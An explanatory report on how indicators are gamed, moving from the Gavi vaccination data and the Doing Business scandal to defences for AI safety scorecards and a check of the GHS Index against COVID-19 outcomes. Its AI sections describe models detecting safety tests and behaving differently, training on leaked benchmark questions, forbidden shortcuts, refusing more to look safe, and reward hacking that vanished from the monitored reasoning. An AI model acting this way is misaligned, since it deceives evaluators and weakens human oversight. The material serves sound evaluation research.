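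Sandefur and Glassman conclude that governments misled donors about vaccination. From 2000, Gavi paid eligible countries $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP3), and relied on the countries' own records to count them. Slides for *The Political Economy of Bad Data* describe the test, which used 91 surveys from 41 African countries. The researchers checked whether official DTP3 figures diverged from the surveys after 2000, and whether figures for measles vaccine, which earned no payment, did the same. They estimate that the policy led countries to overstate DTP3 coverage by 5 per cent.

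*Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* reaches a more favourable conclusion. Its researchers had found gains in official data and repeated the analysis with household surveys, which governments could not inflate to earn payments. In the surveys, Gavi's support raised DTP coverage by 8.2 points and measles coverage by 11.2 points, and the researchers conclude that misreporting does not explain their main results. The two studies are compatible, because vaccination can rise substantially while official records overstate the rise. The measles result also suggests that clinics did not neglect that vaccine, even though it earned no payments.

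Official vaccination figures appear to have become more optimistic since then. WHO and UNICEF check each government's estimate against other evidence and adjust it where necessary. The Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism* examined these adjustments from 1999 to 2017. For poorer countries, the average adjustment stayed at roughly six percentage points, counting increases and cuts alike. In 1999 the increases and cuts almost cancelled out, but by 2017 WHO and UNICEF were cutting low-income countries' figures by an average of six points. They lowered more than a quarter of those figures by at least ten points and raised only 1 per cent by as much. The researchers don't know why the adjustments shifted towards cuts. WHO and UNICEF may have changed their standards, in which case governments' reporting may not have deteriorated.

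### Pressing the people who compile the index

The best-documented case of pressure involves the World Bank's Doing Business report, an index outside the SDGs that ranked 190 countries by how easy it was to start and run a company. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale investigated irregularities in two editions for the Bank's board. Its lawyers searched five million documents, reviewed 80,000 and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*).

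In October 2017, the draft of the World Bank's Doing Business 2018 report ranked China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. China had improved, but countries ranked near it had improved more. Chinese officials had complained for months that the report undervalued their reforms. The investigators did not consider these complaints improper. The Bank was also negotiating an increase in its capital, and China's support mattered. Over a few days, senior staff considered several ways to raise China's rank.

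| Option | China's rank | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the data as calculated | 85 | The team approved this version for printing on 16 October |
| Add Hong Kong's data to China's | 70 | Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected it for political reasons |
| Use the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of an average | No useful gain | Other countries with two cities would also have risen |
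| Change three of China's own data points | 78 | The Bank published this version |

The three changes affected starting a business, legal rights for borrowers and lenders, and paying taxes. The team looked for data points that a reasonable person might question. For example, experts disagreed about a Chinese law on secured loans, so staff could justify giving more credit for it. No other country had such a law, so the change would not affect any other country's score. Together the three changes added less than one point to China's score but lifted it seven places. Where many countries have similar scores, a small change to the data can noticeably change a country's rank.

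Machen and colleagues conclude that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, put pressure on the team, and that Georgieva and her adviser Simeon Djankov later did too. They found no evidence that Kim directly ordered improper changes. Djankov denied having any role in revising the report. Georgieva, who headed the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by the time of the investigation, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with its findings about her, according to Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship 'doing business' report after investigation*. The IMF's board reviewed the matter in October 2021 and kept her in her post.

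In the 2020 edition, Jordan led the draft list of most improved countries. The investigators found that Djankov, by then a senior manager at the Bank, told staff to find a way to remove it from first place. An employee checked Jordan's reforms and found the data correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Djankov also had the team leave out three reforms it had confirmed in Azerbaijan, whose government he distrusted. He maintained that this was the right decision. Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reports that the omission lowered Azerbaijan's score by nearly two points, and that the correct data would have placed it among the ten most improved countries. A reader who looks only for suspicious rises would miss a case like Azerbaijan's.

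Staff went along with changes they knew were wrong because they feared for their jobs. Some had short contracts, and losing one could have meant leaving the United States. The team also had few written rules. Employees said that nobody should announce a new method and apply it in the same edition, but none could produce a written rule against it.

The Bank also had a financial interest. It sold advice to governments, including advice on how to do better in Doing Business, and a higher rank made the advice look effective. Saudi Arabia was a large customer. SaferAI has a much smaller version of this problem, since it scored a safety framework that it had helped G42 write.

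Paul Romer, a former chief economist of the World Bank, recalls in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had already warned that staff could easily manipulate the rankings. But the process that ended the report began in June 2020, when staff raised concerns internally. The Bank announced a pause in publication that August in its *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020). In December it published corrections and still planned another edition (World Bank, 2020). It discontinued the report on 16 September 2021, the day it released WilmerHale's findings (World Bank, 2021).

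Its successor, Business Ready, covered 50 economies in 2024 and 101 in 2025, and the World Bank promises to cover 164 by the end of 2026 (*Business Ready 2025*, 2025). It publishes scores for three pillars and ten topics instead of one overall rank. About 5,000 local experts and 58,000 firms supplied the data for 2025, and outsiders can download the detailed figures and reproduce the results. The World Bank's *General Methodology* also requires clear approval protocols. Governments deal with the team through structured channels, such as online questionnaires to validate data and meetings that cover the project in general terms.

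People still calculate an overall rank, even though it has been dropped. Context.ph's *Philippines climbs, reforms power business confidence* ranked the Philippines 53rd out of 101 economies and reported that the government wants the country to be in the top 20 per cent.

### Whether gaming grows with the stakes

If people game a number because something depends on it, governments should have little reason to game the SDG indicators, since they are neither fined for missing a target nor paid for reaching one. In 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 studies and found that the SDGs had mostly changed how governments talk about development, with much less effect on laws and budgets. Koerber finds a tendency not to use the indicators at all. The problems researchers have found in governments' Voluntary National Reviews are mostly omissions, not fabrications.

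Researchers may find fewer false figures than omissions because falsification is rarer, or because it is harder to detect. Anyone can spot an omission by comparing a review with the official list, but exposing a false figure takes a second source. Falsification could be rarer because custodian agencies check and adjust the data countries send them, which leaves governments with less to gain from inflating a number.

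DTP3 coverage, itself an SDG indicator, is a counter-example. Countries earned no money under the SDGs for reporting a higher figure, but Gavi paid them for it and relied on the same national records. A scorecard's makers therefore need to know who else rewards the numbers they use. An AI safety score that affects nothing today could be worth gaming next year if an insurer or a government buyer adopts it.

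Doing Business shows that an indicator can be gamed even when countries aren't paid directly for their rank. Governments cared about their reputation with investors, and the World Bank had its own reasons to please some of them.

Large rewards can also produce real results. India's Total Sanitation Campaign promised local governments large payments once they had ended open defecation. The campaign reported building one latrine for every ten rural people between 2001 and 2011. The economist Dean Spears studied its effect by comparing children born in different years, following mortality over a long period, and using a cut-off in the payment rules. He found that infant mortality fell, even though the officials running the programme had little administrative capacity. The latrine count may still be too high, but exaggerating it could hardly have lowered infant mortality.

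Stakes give people a motive to game an indicator, but people also need an opportunity. The school heads who kept the enrolment registers also received the grants, and nobody routinely checked the registers against a household survey. An indicator that an independent party measures may be safer than a self-reported one, even if it carries a larger reward.

### When a ranking brings real reform

The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons have found a good deal of genuine change by governments in response to international ratings. In one study, governments were more likely to outlaw human trafficking after the US State Department began monitoring and grading them. In another, with Rush Doshi, they found that countries changed their business regulations in response to the World Bank's Doing Business rankings, even though the Bank had no power to make them.

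India is their main example. Its government ran a campaign across several ministries to climb the Doing Business table, and began ranking its own states on the same subject. India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. Much of this involved real changes to rules and procedures, but Doing Business measured only Delhi and Mumbai, so the rank did not reflect whether opening a shop in a smaller city had become easier. The state rankings did reward reform outside those two cities.

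An indicator can encourage real reforms that are unwelcome. The Oakland Institute's *A Landmark Victory* (2021), a press release from a research group that had campaigned against Doing Business, accused the ranking of pushing governments to dismantle labour rights and environmental safeguards to attract investors. If that is right, the ranking influenced laws as intended but rewarded the wrong changes. None of the checks below would catch this, because the indicator and the laws moved together. Deciding whether the ranking rewarded the wrong changes requires an argument about what it should measure.

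### Checks that a reader can run

**Comparing the figures with an independent source can reveal gaming.** Sandefur and Glassman compared changes in official and survey figures, which is better than comparing levels because two sources often differ by a constant amount for ordinary reasons, such as covering different age groups. The direction of the gaps also matters, because honest mistakes should fall evenly above and below the survey figures, as they nearly did for vaccination in 1999.

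The independent source can be wrong too. *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* lists two surveys that WHO and UNICEF used for Pakistan in 2012, which put DTP3 coverage at 65 and 81 per cent. Half of the lower figure came from parents' memories instead of vaccination cards. Surveys can also overstate coverage. Collins et al. (2024), in *Survey measurement of vaccine acceptance and uptake in LMICs*, compared 11 ways of asking people about vaccination in 14 countries and found that self-reported uptake was typically much higher than official records. A single gap between two sources shows that at least one is wrong, but working out which requires a third source or a change in the gap.

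**Bunching at a threshold can be a sign of gaming.** If a reward depends on reaching a pass mark, unusually many results may just pass and too few just fail. Chinese cities used to earn credit for each "blue sky" day, when an air pollution index was 100 or lower. Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang found in 2014 that about half of the cities they studied reported suspicious figures around that cut-off.

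The simplest test is to count the results in a narrow band on each side of the pass mark. Suppose 20 results fall within one point of it and 16 of them are above. If results were equally likely to fall on either side, 16 or more would be above it about 0.6 per cent of the time. Results can also bunch above the pass mark without gaming, for example when a teacher gives extra lessons to pupils who are about to fail. The test needs many results near the pass mark, so it can't be used on nine companies' overall grades.

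**Jumps that coincide with a change in rules or payments are worth checking.** If the definition changed, the reader should ask for figures for the earlier years under the new definition, or calculate them. Slums looked less common in 2005 than in 2001 mostly because nobody had recalculated the 2001 figure under the new definition. *Business Ready 2025* warns that a change in score since 2024 may reflect reforms, wider coverage or a revised method.

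Changes between a draft and the published version deserve the same scrutiny. The World Bank's own review looked at data that staff had altered after the formal checks. A late correction that applies one rule to every country is usually less suspicious than one that affects a single country. The Doing Business team chose its changes to China's data because they would not affect other countries. Outsiders can check this only if the scorecard's makers publish a dated log of changes.

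**Comparison with unrewarded measures.** One way to check for gaming is to see whether a measure that depends on the same work as the indicator, but earns no reward, also moves. Measles vaccination is such a measure for DTP3 because the same clinics give both. The invented figures below show how the vaccination study combined this check with the timing and the independent source.

| | Rise in official figures | Rise in surveys | Gap |
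|---|---|---|---|
| DTP3, before payments | 4 points | 3 points | 1 point |
| DTP3, after payments | 12 points | 6 points | 6 points |
| Measles, before payments | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| Measles, after payments | 7 points | 5 points | 2 points |

The gap for DTP3 grew by five points after the payments began. The gap for measles grew by one point, presumably because the records generally got worse. Subtracting that point leaves four points of inflation that the payments probably caused. The surveys also show a real rise of six points in DTP3, so the improvement was not all gaming.

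Different kinds of gaming produce different patterns.

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The indicator, its neighbours and an independent source all improve | Real improvement |
| The indicator improves in both sources, but its neighbours stall or get worse | Effort has moved to what counts |
| The indicator improves only in the official figures | Someone has shaped the data at the source |
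| The improvement disappears under the old definition | Redefinition |
| One country's score changes after the final review | Pressure on the compilers |

A new clinic register or a revised population estimate can produce some of the same patterns as gaming, so a reader who finds such a pattern should ask whoever produced the figures to explain it before concluding that the indicator was gamed.

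## Protecting AI safety scores from gaming

An official may inflate a vaccination count, but counting doesn't change whether a child is vaccinated. Companies can similarly write policies, train models and choose versions with a safety score in mind, much as Kenyan school heads kept registers with the grant in mind. But an AI model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, even if nobody at the company intends it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high grade, which can include behaviour that appears only when there are signs of a test.

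The checks used on country figures, such as independent surveys, are better at catching false data than at catching a model that behaves well only when tested. If a school head invents pupils, a household survey can contradict the false register. But the test records for such a model are accurate, and the mistake is to assume that it behaves the same way outside the test.

### Policies written to fit a rubric

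A company that knows the scoring rules can write a policy to match them. SaferAI publishes its criteria and its reasoning for each score, so a company could copy the best wording from its competitors' frameworks and score about 54 per cent without changing its practices. Keeping the rules secret would make this harder, but outsiders could not check the scores.

The AI Safety Index is somewhat harder to game in this way because the Future of Life Institute lets reviewers decide how much each indicator counts within a domain, so a company can't tell which document would raise its score the most. However, two reviewers may weigh the same evidence differently. In the risk assessment domain, the institute also gives credit for tests a company has carried out but not for those it has only promised.

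Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth between December 2025 and July 2026 shows how hard it is to tell better practice from better paperwork. Meta could have risen without improving its score. Its D in December meant a score from 1.0 to just under 1.3 on the institute's scale, and in July every company below it scored less than 0.9. Any score in its old band would therefore have put Meta fourth, because the two companies that had ranked between it and the top three had both dropped.

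Meta's score rose to 1.32, a gain of at most 0.32. The institute credits the company with a published framework that describes risks and threat scenarios in more detail, and with bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) that cover catastrophic risks. The framework is only a document, though a company can hardly describe a threat well without thinking about it. The bounties are closer to a change in practice, provided that Meta pays them and fixes the flaws people report.

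Meta's best grade is the C- for its safety framework. It got a D- for current harms, the domain that relies most on tests of models, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C-. That domain gained two indicators in July and the panel gained a member, so the two editions are not quite comparable. The grades support the conclusion that Meta's documents improved and that at least one of its programmes may have too, but they give no sign that its models behave more safely. A stronger conclusion would require the institute to publish grades for each indicator in both editions, and someone to run the same tests on Meta's models from both dates.

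### Public, private and rotating questions

If a benchmark's questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data. A developer may put them there on purpose or may collect them from the web with everything else. The model can then do well on those questions without doing any better on new ones. Four of the five evaluations in Artificial Analysis's Safety Index are public, and so are the questions in several benchmarks the Future of Life Institute uses.

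One way to detect gaming is to write private questions of the same kind and compare the results. Suppose a model refuses 97 per cent of 400 public harmful requests but only 88 per cent of 400 private ones. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about two points, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of nine. If other models also drop by nine points, the private questions are probably harder, but if they drop by only two, the first model was probably trained on the public questions or very similar ones.

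Gray Swan keeps all its benchmark questions private so that they don't end up in training data. This means outsiders can't spot a badly written question or rerun the test. Gray Swan tries to make up for this by publishing its method and a log of changes, and by offering a way to report errors.

Testing can also expose private questions to developers. To test a model whose weights are not public, the tester usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers. The developer can promise not to keep them or train on them, but the tester has no easy way to check. A private test therefore deserves less trust the longer it has been in use.

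Scorecard makers can replace questions regularly, but this makes editions harder to compare. If they replace 100 of a test's 500 questions each time, they can measure a model's progress on the 400 that stay. For a model that gets about 90 per cent right, chance moves a score on 400 questions by about 1.5 points, so the makers can detect a change of five points but not of one. Keeping only 100 questions would double the uncertainty to three points. The questions that stay longest are also the most likely to leak. The new questions give some protection, because a model that improves only on the old ones has probably seen them.

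Gray Swan also gets fresh material from public competitions, of which it has run 19 since September 2024. Participants try to get around models' safeguards for prize money, without knowing which model they are attacking. In the November 2026 round, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 per cent succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3 per cent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

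Such a contest is hard to train for, but its results are hard to compare between rounds because the attackers may have improved. Including the same reference model in every round helps. Suppose attacks on the reference succeed 4 per cent of the time in the first round and 6 per cent in the second, so the attackers have become 1.5 times as effective. A new model with a 5 per cent rate in the second round would have had about 3.3 per cent in the first. If its predecessor had 5 per cent in the first round, the new model is better, although the raw figures are equal. This assumes that the attackers improved equally against the reference and the new model. An open-weight model makes the best reference because the tester can keep a copy after the developer replaces it.

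### Testing the version that people use

A company with several versions of a model can have all of them scored and publish the best result. The best-known evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks general quality rather than safety by having people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies could test many private versions there and withhold the poor results. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study and defended testing before release as a service to developers.

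A company that tests several versions and reports the best score benefits partly from luck. If all the versions are equally good and their scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of ten points, the best score will be too high by about six points on average with two versions, 12 with five, and 20 with 27. In reality some versions are better than others, and releasing the best one is ordinary product development. The score is misleading when the public sees only the best result, inflated by luck, or when the company releases a different version.

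This matters for safety scorecards too, because they depend on other people's rankings. The Future of Life Institute used the same Arena's leaderboard from 11 April 2026 to help decide which companies were close enough to the frontier to include in its index. The ranking affects which companies get a safety grade, but not the grade itself.

Scorecard makers can reduce gaming by testing only what the public can use and by running the tests themselves. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, so the score includes the effect of any filters the developer has added. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without such filters, since anyone who downloads a model can leave them out. This is a sensible way to measure what a determined person could do, but it means the index compares bare open-weight models with closed models plus their filters. Readers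 who want to know which company trains its models better need separate scores for the closed models and their filters.

Testing the public version also requires retesting it whenever it changes. Gray Swan dates each of its 78 model reports, but a developer can adjust its filters the day after a test, so an old score for a closed model may not apply to the current version.

### Refusing more in order to look safe

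A company can also raise a safety score by training its model to refuse more, so Artificial Analysis scores answers to harmless requests too. It matches harmful requests with harmless ones of the same type, such as dangerous and ordinary questions about computer security. Otherwise, a model could do well on the harmless requests by answering questions about recipes, even if it refused anything that mentions a virus.

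This defence works only for the kinds of request in the test, which for now involve harms that almost everyone condemns. People would agree less about a novelist's questions on poisoning or a security worker's request for attack code, and a company whose model refuses too many of these requests would score no lower in the index. Artificial Analysis plans to add areas that need more judgement.

### Whether safety tests measure capability

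A safety score can rise just because models are becoming more capable. For example, a test that asks which of two actions is more ethical also tests whether a model understands the question. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks and general ability tests, and found that many of the safety scores closely followed general capability. A company could therefore present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

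The study did not find this for every benchmark. On tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse, because knowing more lowers the score. The study's correlations are a reason to check today's tests, but they can't predict the results because they come from models that companies have long since replaced. Artificial Analysis makes the check easy by plotting its safety scores and refusal rates against each model's general capability.

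Where safety scores are related to capability, the scorecard's makers can estimate how much of the variation in safety scores capability explains. At a correlation of 0.8, it explains 64 per cent (0.8 squared) of the variation between models. The makers can then fit a line through all the models and measure how far each model's safety score lies above or below it.

| Model | Capability | Safety score | Score expected at that capability | Difference |
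|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 76 | 80 | −4 |
| B | 50 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 74 | 70 | +4 |

In this invented example, A has the highest safety score, but it scores lower than its capability would predict, while C scores higher. A buyer should still care mostly about the raw score, since a model that avoids harm because it is more capable still avoids harm. The difference between the actual and predicted scores is more useful for judging whether a company's safety work achieved anything.

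Some newer safety problems get worse as models improve. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. A more capable model can also do better on a safety test because it recognises the test, a possibility the 2024 study did not consider.

### Models that recognise tests

OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answer evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarises a report in The Decoder. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. They have mostly measured it by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and some also examine the model's internal activity.

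*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost no evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize a test, to nearly the level of American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. The findings came from the lab Neo Research and also covered Kimi K2.6, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

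A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Anthropic encourages its Claude models to behave consistently whether or not they see signs of a test, and considers it fine for them to say that something looks like one. A scorecard maker needs to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, and in which direction.

Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring this. For each audit transcript, an investigator examined the model's internal activity and a judge scored the result from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that treating the situation as a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The post fairly complains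 that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether treating the situation as a test made those choices better or worse, so readers can't correct the safety results for this effect.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found that all six models they studied behaved worse in tests than in real use, though one might expect the opposite. They gave AI agents long tasks that included a warning, restriction or obstacle, and compared the agents' choices with comparable ones in real use.

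The gaps seem to have arisen because the models often misjudged what a test was about. They were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. When the researchers told the models only that the task was an evaluation, the success rate did not change significantly. Stating the purpose correctly raised the success rate substantially, and stating a wrong purpose lowered it.

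If a model has seen descriptions of a public benchmark in training, it may in effect already have been told the benchmark's purpose, so its score could rise even if the questions haven't leaked. Hsu and Arnesen didn't test this, but it follows fairly directly from their result.

A smaller experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, gives the more worrying result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Half the runs included an added sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

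| Model | Runs with a shortcut, no notice | Runs with a shortcut, with notice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |

The newer model took fewer shortcuts whether or not it was told about the test, so any scorecard would have recorded an improvement. But telling the model affected the score much more than before, and a tester who gave notice would have found about a fifth as many shortcuts as one who didn't. On a separate task with weak grading, Fable 5.2 still exploited the weakness, seemingly about as often as the earlier Opus 5.5.

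The experiment took a couple of days and used a single type of task, and the researcher calls it very tentative. It also contradicts the OpenAI study less than it seems to. The added sentence told the model that the test measured its behaviour, which comes close to stating the test's purpose, and stating the purpose made the difference in the OpenAI study.

Low scores on tests of cheating are therefore hard to interpret. On Gray Swan's benchmark of how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Astra probably does cheat less, because it would have to recognise tests far more often than Hydrogen to explain the whole difference. But the 0.8 per cent alone doesn't show how often Astra cheats when nothing suggests a test.

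### The Gemini 4 Argon result

Google has published an unusually clear measurement of an indicator that improved while what it was meant to track got worse. The measurement concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high grade in training through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the grader's checks without solving the problem.

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out whether a model is taking shortcuts. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty meant for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well, as it explained in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

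| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Talk of hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61 per cent while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, so anyone who watched only the reasoning would have missed the rise. If those signs rise in step with the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61 per cent fall would then come from the model writing less about hacking even when it still mentioned it.

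The cases of gaming in the development indicators are less clear-cut than Google's. Vaccination did rise in the countries that overstated it, and in India enrolment was flat while reading got worse. Researchers also had to work out the causes years later from surveys that other people had designed. Google measured the indicator and the behaviour separately in the same run, and found that talk of hacking fell while the behaviour rose. In a similar run with the reasoning hidden from the grading process, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

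The evidence is limited because it comes from one small run that was not part of any model Google released. The signs of hacking in the solutions are themselves an indicator, so the true number of hacks may have risen by more or less than 26 per cent. Google also studied its own training, and an outside group would need access to a similar run to repeat the work.

Scorecards should not reward models for rarely writing about shortcuts in their reasoning, because that would push companies towards the kind of training that went wrong here. Scorecard makers should instead ask each company whether it penalises what its models write in their reasoning, and give credit to those that credibly say they do not. Google says that it avoids such penalties, and cites this run as an example of why.

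The written reasoning is becoming less useful for other reasons. The AI Security Institute finds that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing any reasoning, and that they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at this, but nobody knew when Google released it because the benchmark for it did not exist yet.

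### Who pays the tester

Private questions and careful sampling don't help if the tester has a reason to please the company. Staff at the World Bank altered rankings partly because the Bank had business with the governments it ranked, and AI testers have similar ties to the companies they test.

Gray Swan scores models and also sells ways to protect them. On 2 December 2026 it added results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so its tracker now scores a model that carries its name. Gray Swan has a published independence policy. More than 20 organisations besides NVIDIA and Microsoft supported Artificial Analysis's work on its list of risks, and some of them, including Gray Swan, sell security or testing. These connections don't show that a score is wrong, and people who know how to attack models usually work for firms that charge for it. But readers should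 know about the connections before they read the scores.

The best evidence on how to pay evaluators comes from audits of factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which some factories were assigned a random auditor, a central fund paid the fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered.

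AI companies could pay into a common fund in the same way, and the fund could assign testers to models. Someone would have to run the fund and decide who qualifies as a tester, and random assignment may not achieve much when only a handful of firms qualify. Companies can also influence evaluators through access. An evaluator that wants to test a model before release needs the company's permission, and may worry about losing it after a harsh report. The Future of Life Institute already asks companies about their ties to each tester, and could also ask whether they have ever withdrawn a tester's access.

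### Choosing defences

| Defence | What it protects against | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Training on test questions | Outsiders can't inspect the test | Developers may keep the questions they receive |
| New questions in each edition | Leaked questions | Weaker comparison between editions | Models that recognise tests in general |
| Harmless requests | Refusing everything | More questions, and a dispute over weights | Requests that need judgement |
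| Testing the public version | Choosing a lucky or special version | A new test for every release | Unannounced changes between tests |
| Runs with and without notice of the test | Behaviour that depends on the test | Twice as many runs | Tests that a model recognises without notice |
| Testers paid from a common fund | Pressure from the companies scored | Someone has to run the fund | Companies still control access |

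A scorecard maker with little money should start by including harmless requests and testing the public version of each model, since both mostly depend on choosing the right things to test. The next step is to add private questions. The first set can be small, because even 100 questions can reveal a large gap between public and private results.

It costs more to test a model both with and without telling it about the test, especially on long agent tasks. Scorecard makers can do this only for the tests where a change in behaviour would matter most, such as those on cheating or ignoring restrictions. They should publish both results and rank by the worse one. Otherwise, a company could raise its score by training a model to behave well only when it is told about a test.

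The most informative comparison is between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use, but outsiders can't make it. Only the developer can see how its model behaves in real use, and privacy limits what it can share. OpenAI has begun to track this gap for its own models. A scorecard could ask every company for the same figure, along with how it chose the real cases. Some companies would decline and others would choose flattering cases, so readers would need to be as sceptical of the answers as of any other self-report. Still, a company that reports a large gap should get credit for disclosing it, because the disclosure gives readers a reason to distrust its good test results.

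## Checking a ranking against actual harm and risk

A ranking can be free of gaming, hold up under every reasonable set of weights, and still fail to predict the harm that readers expect it to. Checking this means comparing the scores with what happened afterwards. Researchers have done this many times, with conflicting results, for a ranking of countries' readiness for epidemics made just before COVID-19.

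### Fixing the outcome in advance

Anyone running such a check should settle five things before looking at the results:

1. the outcome that the score should predict, such as deaths per million people
2. the source of the outcome data and the dates it covers
3. the adjustments for conditions outside a subject's control, such as the age of a country's population
4. a simple rival, such as income per person, that the score has to beat
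5. the result that would count as a failure

Each of these choices can change the answer, and a researcher who makes them after seeing the outcome may favour the options that suit them. The best time to make them is the day the scorecard comes out. The rival predictor matters because a score that takes months to compile adds little if a figure anyone can look up predicts just as well.

### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

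In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, published the Global Health Security (GHS) Index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, and the average was about 40. Within months nearly every country faced the same new disease, COVID-19, so the pandemic was an unusually good test of the index.

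*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared the index with the pandemic record of 36 OECD countries up to 15 May 2020. It ranked the countries on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries, then averaged the four ranks. On that average, the United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th, while New Zealand, which was 35th in the index, came first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41, so countries that the index rated as better prepared tended to do worse.

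The recovery data in that study are poor. They show recoveries of 0.45 per cent of cases in the United Kingdom and 124 per cent in New Zealand, presumably because the two countries kept records differently. But ranking by deaths alone gave a similar result, with the United States 29th and the United Kingdom 33rd of the 36.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, followed deaths until 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores had more deaths per million, with a correlation of 0.31. Age explained much more. Each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10 per cent higher, and once the researchers adjusted for age and other conditions, the index did not predict death rates.

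They also tested the Joint External Evaluation, a separate review of countries' health defences under the World Health Organization. Its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the GHS Index and did no better at predicting deaths, so two scorecards can agree closely even when neither predicts the outcome well.

By 2022 most published tests had found that the index failed, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

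### What changed when researchers corrected the death counts

Countries with good laboratories and registries record more of their deaths, so they can look worse than countries that record a smaller share. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimated that high-income countries recorded about 75 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths up to the end of 2021, and sub-Saharan Africa about 9 per cent. At those rates, if a country in each group lost 1,000 people per million, the first would report 750 deaths per million and the second 90. A 10 per cent higher score on the GHS Index was associated with a 10.6 per cent higher share of deaths recorded. The early studies had therefore partly measured how completely countries recorded their deaths.

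An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), used estimates of excess deaths instead of reported deaths. Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected in normal times. The study covered 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. The researchers adjusted for age by dividing each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at American rates for their age. Before this adjustment, the correlation with the index was 0.11, which could easily be chance. Afterwards it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths relative to the number expected from their age structure. The link remained when the researchers held income per person constant.

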